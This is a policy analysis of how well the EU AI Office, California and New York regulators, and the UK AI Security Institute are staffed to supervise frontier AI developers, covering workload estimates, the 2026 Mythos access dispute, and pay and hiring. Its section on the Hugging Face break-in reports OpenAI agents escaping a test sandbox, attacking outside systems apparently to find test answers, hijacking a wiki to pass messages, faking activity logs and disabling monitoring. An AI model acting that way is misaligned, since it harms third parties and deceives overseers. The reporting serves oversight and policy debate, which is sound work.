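This comparison excludes the eight positions at California's Department of Justice because they are for enforcement, though some of those staff could read system cards while looking for violations.

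New York will receive nearly the same filings in 2027, plus the disclosure statements, which take little technical work. It would need 1.6 people at half time to check its confidential filings, and 8.6 to check the published documents as well. DIGIT's appropriation could easily pay for nine specialists. The two states' summaries will probably overlap heavily, so one good reviewer could do much of the work for both if the states agreed to share it.

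#### The assumption that matters most

The result depends most on how long it takes to check one claim. The EU's total for checking evidence is 4,160 + 176*h* hours, where *h* is the hours per claim and 176 is the number of claims (44 releases with four claims each). The total is 5,920 hours at 10 hours per claim, and 32,320 hours at 160 hours per claim, which is what two people could work in ten business days.

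The number of releases matters less. Checking would take 7,400 hours with 25 releases a year and 16,400 with 70. The share of time that staff can spend on filings has an effect somewhere in between. If it were a quarter instead of a half, the office would have 8,400 hours and could not check everything.

The EU's 21 technical staff can keep up if checking a claim takes no more than about 72 hours, or nine working days, on average. Nine days seems optimistic for the claim about AI research in the 5.2 card, because the reviewer would need internal records and probably several rounds of questions. A day might be enough for a routine claim about a model barely different from its predecessor. AI tools could reduce the average a good deal, for instance by searching thousands of transcripts for the few that matter, but the office would have to be careful about giving confidential filings to a model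 made by one of the companies it supervises.

A supervisor could ration the work by spending 150 hours on one claim in ten and 20 hours on each of the others. The average would be 33 hours per claim, well under the break-even point. Choosing which claims get 150 hours is the hard part, and it also takes technical staff.

### Public documents and their other readers

One argument for small staffs is that much of this material is public and many people outside government read it. Mowshowitz, for example, published his review of the 5.2 card two days after the release, and cheema's criticism came a day later. Both found a substantive problem at no cost to the taxpayer.

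Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, read the June card more systematically, comparing it with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google (Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). They assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, without testing the models. This free comparison is very useful to a supervisor because it shows which developers leave out what others report.

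On the estimate above, though, outsiders save the office few hours by reading. The public half of the EU's reading takes 44 × 20 = 880 hours, which is 8 percent of the work of checking the evidence. The office would still have more than 10,000 hours of work if it stopped reading system cards.

Outsiders could save much more time by showing a supervisor where to look. If their criticism let the AI Office check one claim per release instead of four, the time per release would fall from 200 hours to 80, and the total from 11,200 hours to 5,920, about a third of the hours the technical staff have available. I think this is the best version of the argument, and it makes a smaller office considerably more credible.

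Outside readers concentrate on the best-known models, so the 14 releases from smaller developers might not get this scrutiny. Outside readers can also use only the published evidence. Cheema could show that the card leaves out the effect of evaluation awareness, but only Anthropic, or a supervisor with the power to ask for it, can supply that information.

Confidential filings have almost no readers outside the company except the agency that receives them. Outside evaluators such as METR see some internal material, but by agreement with the company. If nobody at the Office of Emergency Services understands an internal-use summary, probably nobody else outside the company will read it.

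The estimate supports this reply but changes its implication. By this estimate, reading California's confidential filings takes 128 hours a year, or 16 working days for one person. The state does not need a large staff for this, but it does need a way to ask questions about weak claims and at least one reader who can recognise them.

Suppose a developer wrote in a confidential summary that AI had sped up its research less than twofold, and that the risk from internal use was therefore low. When Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in its public card, Mowshowitz disputed it within two days and could cite METR's estimate against it. The confidential summary would go to an office with two positions, and whoever held them would have to spot the problem without help from outside critics.

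## Two events of 2026 that tested the supervisors

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the European Commission spent months trying to get access to the model. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both events came early for the supervisors, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August and California's funding for SB 53 staff began on 1 July.

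### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of mostly American organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan, so they could fix weaknesses in their software. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated it before the rollout, and no other government body outside the US was known to have access, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

The AI Office had to rely on Anthropic's published system card and on what the company told it. The two were in talks by 17 April, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said Anthropic's commitment to the Code of Practice obliged it to assess and reduce the risks of a service whether or not it offered that service in Europe. The Commission therefore thought its rules applied to Mythos,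 but it could not check what Anthropic said about the model.

#### Four months without access

Members of the European Parliament debated the model in committee on 6 May and called the EU's rules insufficient (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once the AI Office had its powers (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At another briefing, he said the Commission had already tried for weeks to get access, without success (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

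Anthropic then offered ENISA, not the AI Office, a place in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use Mythos to secure software, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). This would have helped the EU defend its computer systems, but it would have helped less with supervision, because finding flaws in software with a model doesn't show whether the developer assessed the model's risks properly. Müller had also asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on such models. In her reply, Virkkunen said that ENISA supports the Commission's digital department and its cybersecurity unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported. That unit is not part of the AI Office.

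The US government intervened before ENISA could start. It ordered Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide three days after Fable's public release in June, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" after what MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) described as an export ban. Two weeks earlier, CEPS had listed ENISA among the organisations with access, but the Commission was in a better position to know whether ENISA had it.

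The Commission does not appear to have announced that the AI Office tested Mythos Preview or gained access to it. The office could have obtained access privately after 2 August, but by then Anthropic had released newer models, so testing the April version would have been less useful.

#### Whether more staff would have helped

More evaluators would not have given the AI Office a right to access the model. Mythos appeared after the AI Act's duties for developers began but before the Commission could enforce them, a temporary gap in the law. The US order was a separate obstacle, and it could return. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story from before the order, reported that EU access would probably need American approval. If Washington forbade a transfer that Brussels demanded, Anthropic would have to break either US or EU rules,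 however many people worked in the AI Office.

One sign that capacity also mattered is that ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on "secure access" on the European side when the offer became public, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. A supervisor can't responsibly run a model with unusual hacking ability on an ordinary office network. Before the model arrives, the supervisor needs secure computers, vetted staff and rules for handling what they find. The US order came soon afterwards, so it is unclear how long the EU would have taken to set this up.

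The UK's institute tested Mythos although it had no law to enforce, and found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time, according to CEPS. Developers may give an established team of evaluators access that the law does not provide because the team can offer them useful results. But the UK also has closer security ties to the US than the Commission does, which could also explain the access, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

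In May, OpenAI agreed to share its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office, while Anthropic was keeping the office waiting. Both companies were dealing with the same staff, which is evidence against the idea that the office was simply too small for companies to bother with. But OpenAI was also offering the model to businesses and governments, so it may have wanted customers and goodwill more than an evaluation.

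Müller's question about technical capacity therefore remains unanswered. The safety unit's cybersecurity specialists had the right background for this model, but if they never had access to it, the episode did not test their skill. It does show that in spring 2026 the EU could not examine a frontier model unless the developer agreed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

About 700 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

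Most of the public account comes from OpenAI and from researchers it allowed to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their findings in late August. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A supervisor would need answers to those questions to decide whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, so the public reports would not have been enough.

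#### What the AI Office heard, and from whom

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that two providers had informed the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The other provider was Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. If the official was right, the office knew about OpenAI's role by 21 July, twelve days before it gained any enforcement powers.

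Other incidents came to light later, and the reporting of those was patchier.

| Incident | Who made it public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic's model and three organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic informed the office; a formal report is unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | Reuters | Yes, on an unknown date |
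| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, a software registry | Independent security researchers | None by 18 September |

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI's account is right, the company may have had nothing to report.

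The sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German wiki, which the agents had taken over to leave each other messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a report but would not say when. OpenAI may have filed it only after the story came out. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay".

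No supervisor discovered any of these incidents. More staff would probably not have changed that, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records and on the computers of the organisations affected. A larger office could still follow up public reports faster and ask each developer what else had happened.

#### Whether EU law covered the incident

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office about the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that it probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

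DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that the attack involved both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe. This supports a duty to report, because a provider has duties for a model on the market even while it runs further tests on it. If only the unreleased model had escaped, the exemption would have been a much stronger defence, although the harm to Hugging Face could have been the same.

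This is a gap in the law, or at least an uncertainty, and it affects how the office should use its staff. Specialists could spend months establishing what the agents did, and the office could still lose in court over the meaning of "testing". The Commission may have found a way round this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would not depend on whether the attack was reportable.

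#### What the Commission did

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Besides the summer's incidents, they covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how much access developers give outside evaluators, Virkkunen told Euractiv. She said some providers received no requests because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On the same day Virkkunen described the first requests to the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. One subject was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where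 they had affected the EU and what had changed since, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

The Commission demanded answers about the attacks almost ten weeks after gaining its powers, and eight weeks later it was still reading them. A staff shortage would explain this pace. The safety unit had 36 people in late July, and it was sending its other requests at the same time. But the Commission had also chosen to try voluntary cooperation first, and it had good reason to be careful about the research exemption. It has not disclosed how many people worked on the case, so the delay alone is weak evidence that the office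 is too small.

The questions are better evidence of what the staff can do. They cover containment, outside evaluation and monitoring, which are the right subjects. The questions and the office's rejection of the documents both companies had volunteered suggest that the office can read a developer's account critically, but not necessarily that it could test such agents itself. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models since August but has not announced using it in this case.

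#### California's Office of Emergency Services

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in charge of homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

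It is unclear when or from whom the office learned of the attack, and it may have known only what the press reported. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, which it did not identify, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Snow's reading of the law on loss of control seems correct, since nobody died or was injured, and ten more specialists would have had to reach the same conclusion.

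The rule on deception is more open to dispute, because it depends on whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, though KQED concluded that the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

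That report appeared 16 days after Snow testified, so he may not have known about the logs. To decide whether the logs changed the answer, the office would have needed someone who could judge how much the faking added to catastrophic risk. Its two positions for SB 53 had been funded for less than six weeks when he testified, and neither requires that skill. The office may still have been right that the risk was too small. Its public statements do not address the question, which is the clearest sign in this episode that technical staff could have mattered.

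The developers' internal-use summaries were another possible source for the office. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so it might have reported this in its second-quarter summary, but outsiders can't check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office could presumably have told her which companies were filing without revealing what they wrote.

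#### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need a report under SB 53 to act. In early September he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying POLITICO). He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company 47 days later, on 16 November.

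The suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, though it had told the public about only 27 of these cases (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

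The gap between 80 and 27 is the most useful fact any supervisor has added to the public record. It apparently came from legal powers of investigation, not a technical evaluation. A lawyer can compare two numbers without knowing how to test an agent. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate or that it should have foreseen the attack, because a court would want to know what a careful developer would have done. Bonta will probably need expert witnesses for that, and the case is too new to show whether his office can find good ones.

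The suit also relies partly on what OpenAI has published about itself. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its later research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Other developers might respond by publishing less, which would hurt supervisors who depend on such documents.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The suit also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, which would probably matter more to the company.

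### If the incidents had been reportable

Several people want to close the gap in California's law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

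A wider definition would replace the legal problem with a staffing problem. If OpenAI had to report 80 incidents in one year, reading the reports would take 640 hours, at the 8 hours per report assumed in the workload estimate above. That is 40 percent of the 1,600 hours that the two people at Emergency Services have for filings. Checking the evidence behind every report, at 80 hours each, would take 6,400 hours, four times what they have.

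They could instead check one report in ten and only read the rest. Checking 8 reports at 80 hours each and reading 72 at 8 hours each would take 1,216 hours, about three quarters of their time, for one company. If five large developers each reported as many incidents, reading alone would take 3,200 hours, twice the staff time the office has. Many incidents would no doubt be minor, and the state could use a short form for those, but someone would still have to notice when a developer described a serious incident as a minor one.

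The AI Office would have trouble too. Checking 80 more reports would raise its estimated yearly work from 11,200 hours to 17,600, slightly more than the 16,800 hours its technical staff can supply.

New York's law will have the same gap from January 2027, but its new office could use its rulemaking power to ask developers about escapes during testing without waiting for the legislature.

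## Hiring and pay compared with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute

Supervisors and AI companies compete for people who can tell a good model evaluation from a bad one. A new technology specialist at the EU AI Office starts on about €53,000 to €77,000 a year before allowances, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body inside the government's science and technology department and has no law to enforce, but it recruits from the same small group of researchers. It does not match company pay either, yet it probably has several times as many technical staff as the AI Office.

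### What the AI Office pays

In its July 2026 call for about 40 recruits, the European Commission offered technology specialists contracts in "function group IV", the EU's top category of contract staff. Experience determines a recruit's starting grade, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). The amounts below come from *Remuneration* (2025), a pay guide by Fusion for Energy, an EU agency that uses the same scale.

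| Professional experience | Grade | Basic pay per month | Basic pay per year | In dollars, at $1.18 to the euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,400 | $63,000 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,400 | $71,000 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | €77,300 | $91,000 |

These rates date from July 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published that year's scales only in December, so slightly higher figures, backdated to July 2026, will probably appear soon. In June, EU Bubble Jobs (2026) listed a Commission post in Brussels with the same type of contract and a matching pay range.

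The scale goes up to €9,335 a month, according to euemployment.eu (2026), but newcomers don't start in the top two grades. Transformer put the pay in the office's 2025 postings at $55,000 to $120,000. The upper end of that range probably includes allowances or the pay of people who have climbed the scale.

The pay is better than it looks because EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax on their salaries, and many of those who move to Brussels from another country get an expatriation allowance. Staff with families also get household and child allowances, which come to about €10,400 a year for a married specialist in grade 14 with one child and rise by about €6,300 for each further child.

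Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but do not compete with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the rigid pay scales leave little room to compete for people on pay. An EU regulation sets the scales, so the Commission can't simply pay evaluators more.

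The European Commission has one way to pay more under the existing rules. In a recent notice for a legal officer, it explained that it can hire "temporary agents" for highly specialised tasks, on the same pay scale as permanent officials. The Commission estimates that an official costs almost twice as much as a contract agent. Offering some of the 40 posts to temporary agents would make those posts much more attractive, but the same money would pay for fewer people.

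### What the two states can pay

As far as is publicly known, neither California nor New York has advertised a job for a frontier model evaluator under its new law. Their budgets give a rough idea of what they could pay. The sums below are the full yearly cost of each job, including benefits and overheads, so the salary is much lower.

| Post | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, contract agent or national expert | $119,000 |
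| EU AI Office, permanent official | $222,000 |
| New York, cannabis enforcement | $170,000 |
| California, digital services team | $250,000 |
| California Department of Justice, SB 53 | $275,000, including consultants |

The digital services team is probably the best guide to what California pays for technical work. The state's Office of Data and Innovation asked for five permanent posts and $1.25 million a year to add engineering and analytics skills, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. If salaries make up 60 percent of such costs, a Californian post pays about $150,000 and a New York one about $100,000. On the same assumption, a deputy attorney general or the Department of Technology's new IT manager would earn about $150,000 to $165,000, though actual pay depends on grade and seniority.

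California's SB 53 posts are therefore few but fairly well funded. A salary of around $150,000 would still be far below what AI companies pay, and many of those companies have their main offices within two hours' drive of Sacramento. But it would be well above what Brussels pays, and could plausibly attract someone who wanted to move into public service.

California can also hire reasonably quickly. The Office of Data and Innovation planned to advertise posts and interview candidates from April to June 2026, and to bring people in from July to September. The Government Operations Agency began advertising posts for a new education council before the Legislature had approved them. If the three SB 53 agencies also advertised early, their staff could have started soon after the money arrived in July.

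### What AI companies pay

Company pay is harder to measure because much of it often comes as shares. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Many people at the UK institute gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

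The seven-figure packages cover technical staff in general, and not everyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities could earn that much. An evaluator five years into a career might earn much less than a specialist in training large models.

Owning shares in AI companies can also create a conflict of interest for supervisors. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid such a conflict. The New York Times reported that the company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. On those figures, stock sold for $10,000 in early 2023 would have been worth as much as $2.25 million by May 2026, before allowing for dilution from new shares.

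The AI Office's new posts are also subject to conflict-of-interest rules, which are most likely to affect the candidates with the most relevant experience. A recruit from a developer might have to sell shares or stay off cases involving a former employer. Staying off those cases would limit the recruit's work, because the office supervises only a dozen or so frontier developers.

### A take-home comparison

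A German evaluator living in London, with eight years' experience and no children, could join the AI Office in Brussels at grade 14, the UK institute, or the London office of an AI company.

The best guide to pay at the AI Security Institute is its advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for researchers who study whether models can hide their behaviour from testers. The institute expected to fill the post at Level 4 (£85,000 to £95,000), or at Level 5 (£105,000 to £115,000) for an exceptional candidate. The table uses the middle of each range.

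The two company offers are assumed figures of $1 million, the bottom of Transformer's seven-figure range, and $300,000, which is deliberately low. The calculations for both treat shares as cash and apply UK income tax and National Insurance for 2026–27. The dollar figures use exchange rates of $1.18 to the euro and $1.34 to the pound.

| Offer | Pay before tax | Take-home pay | Take-home in dollars |
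|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, grade 14 with expatriation allowance | €70,000 | €53,000 | $63,000 |
| UK institute, Level 4 | £90,000 | £62,800 | $84,000 |
| UK institute, Level 5 | £110,000 | £72,400 | $97,000 |
| AI company, low offer | £224,000 | £130,400 | $175,000 |
| AI company, $1 million offer | £746,000 | £407,300 | $546,000 |

The Brussels figure is the least certain. It adds a 16 percent expatriation allowance to basic pay, then deducts 24 percent for insurance, pension and EU tax. The 24 percent comes from a rough calculation for a similar job in EU Jobs Aggregator's *Europol Senior Agent Software Developer Full Stack Java*. That calculation charges insurance and pension contributions on both basic pay and the allowance, but EU rules charge them only on basic pay, so her take-home pay is probably a few thousand euros higher. The UK figures leave out her own pension contributions.

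The low company offer would leave her with almost three times as much as the AI Office, and the higher one with almost nine times as much. Level 4 at the UK institute would leave her with only about $21,000 a year more than the AI Office, and higher London rents could cancel out much of that. If she were married with two children, the EU's family allowances would make the Brussels offer roughly equal to Level 4.

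#### How the UK institute pays more

The institute pays more than the AI Office only because it adds a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At Level 4, ordinary pay is £44,195 and the allowance is £40,805 to £50,805. Without the allowance, the evaluator would earn about $59,000 before tax, less than the AI Office's basic pay of $71,000.

The UK AI Security Institute advertises pay of up to £145,000, and at that level slightly more than half is an allowance for scarce skills. Only senior leaders can earn more, according to The New York Times. The government kept its normal pay scale and added the allowance to it, which is easier than changing the scale for everyone.

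The institute also contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to the employee's pension. At Level 4 this is worth about £12,800 a year, about half what it would be if the percentage also applied to the allowance.

### The AI Office's other hiring obstacles

#### Slow procedures

Applicants for the 40 posts must register in the EU's recruitment database and fill in a separate form for the AI Office by 8 September 2026. The Commission keeps the forms and searches them each time a post becomes free. It may then ask the best matches to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer, and the Commission requires a medical check before recruitment.

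The posts are for 2027, so someone who applied at the deadline could wait four to sixteen months to start. In an earlier round in December 2024, the European Commission planned to interview candidates in early 2025 and have them start from that spring, a wait closer to the "several months" Transformer reported.

Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. He follows the office closely, but he also wants it to be larger, and he did not say how many candidates it lost. The official timetable is stronger evidence for his point, because a good evaluator who waited would have to turn down any other offer without knowing whether the office would ever contact them.

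The first contract lasts one year, nine months of which are probation. This might suit someone on leave from a university, but it's a poor offer for someone who would have to give up a permanent job at a company.

#### Citizenship and languages

Recruits must be EU citizens who know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job. The Commission's legal officer notice sets the level for the second language at upper-intermediate (B2). An Irish researcher who speaks only English would not qualify.

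The citizenship rule probably hurts recruitment more, because many frontier AI researchers are American, British, Chinese or Indian. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's team for breaking through models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American. He could not apply for the same work in Brussels unless he also had EU citizenship.

In 2023 the Commission tried to make an exception for Fiona Scott Morton, an American it had chosen as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after French politicians, including President Emmanuel Macron, objected. An American hired to investigate American AI companies could face similar objections.

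#### National balance

Transformer also reported pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, which it said had slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates. Baneth doubted there was a formal requirement and thought an unspoken political wish for a diverse staff was much more likely.

The Commission's legal officer notice, published in July 2026, supports Baneth. In it, the Commission "strongly" encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no posts for any nationality and promises to choose on merit. Several of those countries train many AI researchers, so a mild preference for their nationals would not necessarily weaken the technical team. Nationality preferences have the least evidence of the obstacles that people describe.

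#### A small pool and an unpopular location

Siddhi Pal, who researches AI policy at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the office could hire more people. She said many of the best move to the United States for higher pay or prefer European cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels. Baneth agreed that it was hard to find people with the right skills and citizenship who were willing to live in Brussels.

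Neither of them estimated the size of the candidate pool, but the AI Office does not need a large one. Twenty good evaluators would roughly double its known technical staff. Many EU citizens already work on AI in London, and the office recruited one of its specialists from the UK AI Security Institute. Location probably matters most to people in their thirties with partners and children, who are also the ones with enough experience to lead an investigation.

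### The two leadership vacancies

In autumn 2025, the AI Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since filled both posts.

The European Commission's AI Office took about 18 months to fill the post of head of its AI safety unit. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, would lead the unit, but he did not take up the post. Matthieu Delescluse got the job in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). His two decades of experience in digital policy should help him run a unit inside the Commission, but the unit still needs technical leadership from someone else.

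That may come from Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford. Politis reported that the office had appointed him chief scientific adviser by about the start of August 2026. Applications for what appears to be the same post had closed some 19 months earlier, in December 2024.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* criticised both vacancies when the office was little more than 100 days old. The US government's AI safety institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety within a similar period. Neither EU post had been filled when the EU's duties for frontier developers began in August 2025, so the unit that would read the companies' safety frameworks had no permanent head. Both were filled by the time the office gained its enforcement powers a year later.

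The Commission has not explained these delays, but internal politics, slow procedures or an unusual combination of requirements are more likely causes than low pay. A head of unit is normally a senior official on a much higher pay scale than a contract agent, and plenty of people inside the Commission would want the job.

### The UK AI Security Institute

#### How it hires

British civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The UK AI Security Institute got permission to depart from this rule for some technical posts, as the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

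The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 the institute's parent department argued that the institute needed rare skills quickly, and that AI companies typically take a candidate from application to first day in one week. The regulator agreed to approve a class of appointments in advance, so the institute did not have to make a case for each hire. At first this covered only a small number of hires, who had to go through several technical and behavioural interviews. After the institute reported on how it had used the permission, the regulator let it hire more people this way.

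As safeguards, the exceptions let departments bring in specialists only for a fixed period, and the regulator publishes the more senior appointments. It has since offered the same approach to other public bodies, so it evidently thinks the experiment worked.

Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute can take more than a week. Candidates for research jobs go through up to six stages, including a technical assessment and a research interview. These at least test the skills the job requires, which a general multiple-choice test may not.

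Nationality is much less of a barrier. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Some posts require security vetting, which can depend on years of residence in the UK, so a new arrival might not be able to work on the most sensitive tests.

#### Size and budget

The UK AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. According to its *About* page, it now has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which probably refers only to technical staff, since there is no sign that the institute lost more than half its people.

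That may be almost five times as many as the AI Office has, if the office has only 21, the minimum estimated earlier for its safety unit. The true ratio is probably lower, because the office also has technically trained people outside that unit.

Funding comparisons are less reliable. The institute's initial £100 million launched a research programme, so it does not cover the same things as the €46.5 million reported for the AI Office.

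The UK AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year. Spread over 250 people, that is £264,000 each. This is well above the highest salary it advertises, so much of the money must go on research grants, computing and other costs. Comparing the full £66 million with the AI Office's salary costs would therefore exaggerate the difference in staffing. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which its own budget may not cover.

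British funding is still growing. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million, presumably over several years, and on 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That would add £40 million a year if spent over three years, but the government may intend a different period.

#### What it does not have to do

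The UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes research, but it can't fine developers or require them to hand over documents. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions. In its answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government described the institute's purpose as "rigorous, scientific research" into serious risks.

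The work itself makes recruitment easier for the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher there can spend months on one question and publish the result, while a technology specialist in Brussels may have to help with case files, meetings with member states and guidelines. The institute also advertises access to unreleased models and ample computing power, which a researcher may value more than another £10,000 in pay.

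Because the institute lacks powers, it also relies on access that companies grant voluntarily and can withdraw. Its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Months earlier, the institute had been the only government body outside the US to test Mythos.

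#### Keeping people

The institute has also had trouble with continuity in its leadership. By November 2026 its careers page listed Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, two of its best-known researchers, as its former chief scientist and research director. Adam Beaumont was its interim director in May. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who came from OpenAI, became vice-chair in September and also began advising a government taskforce on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

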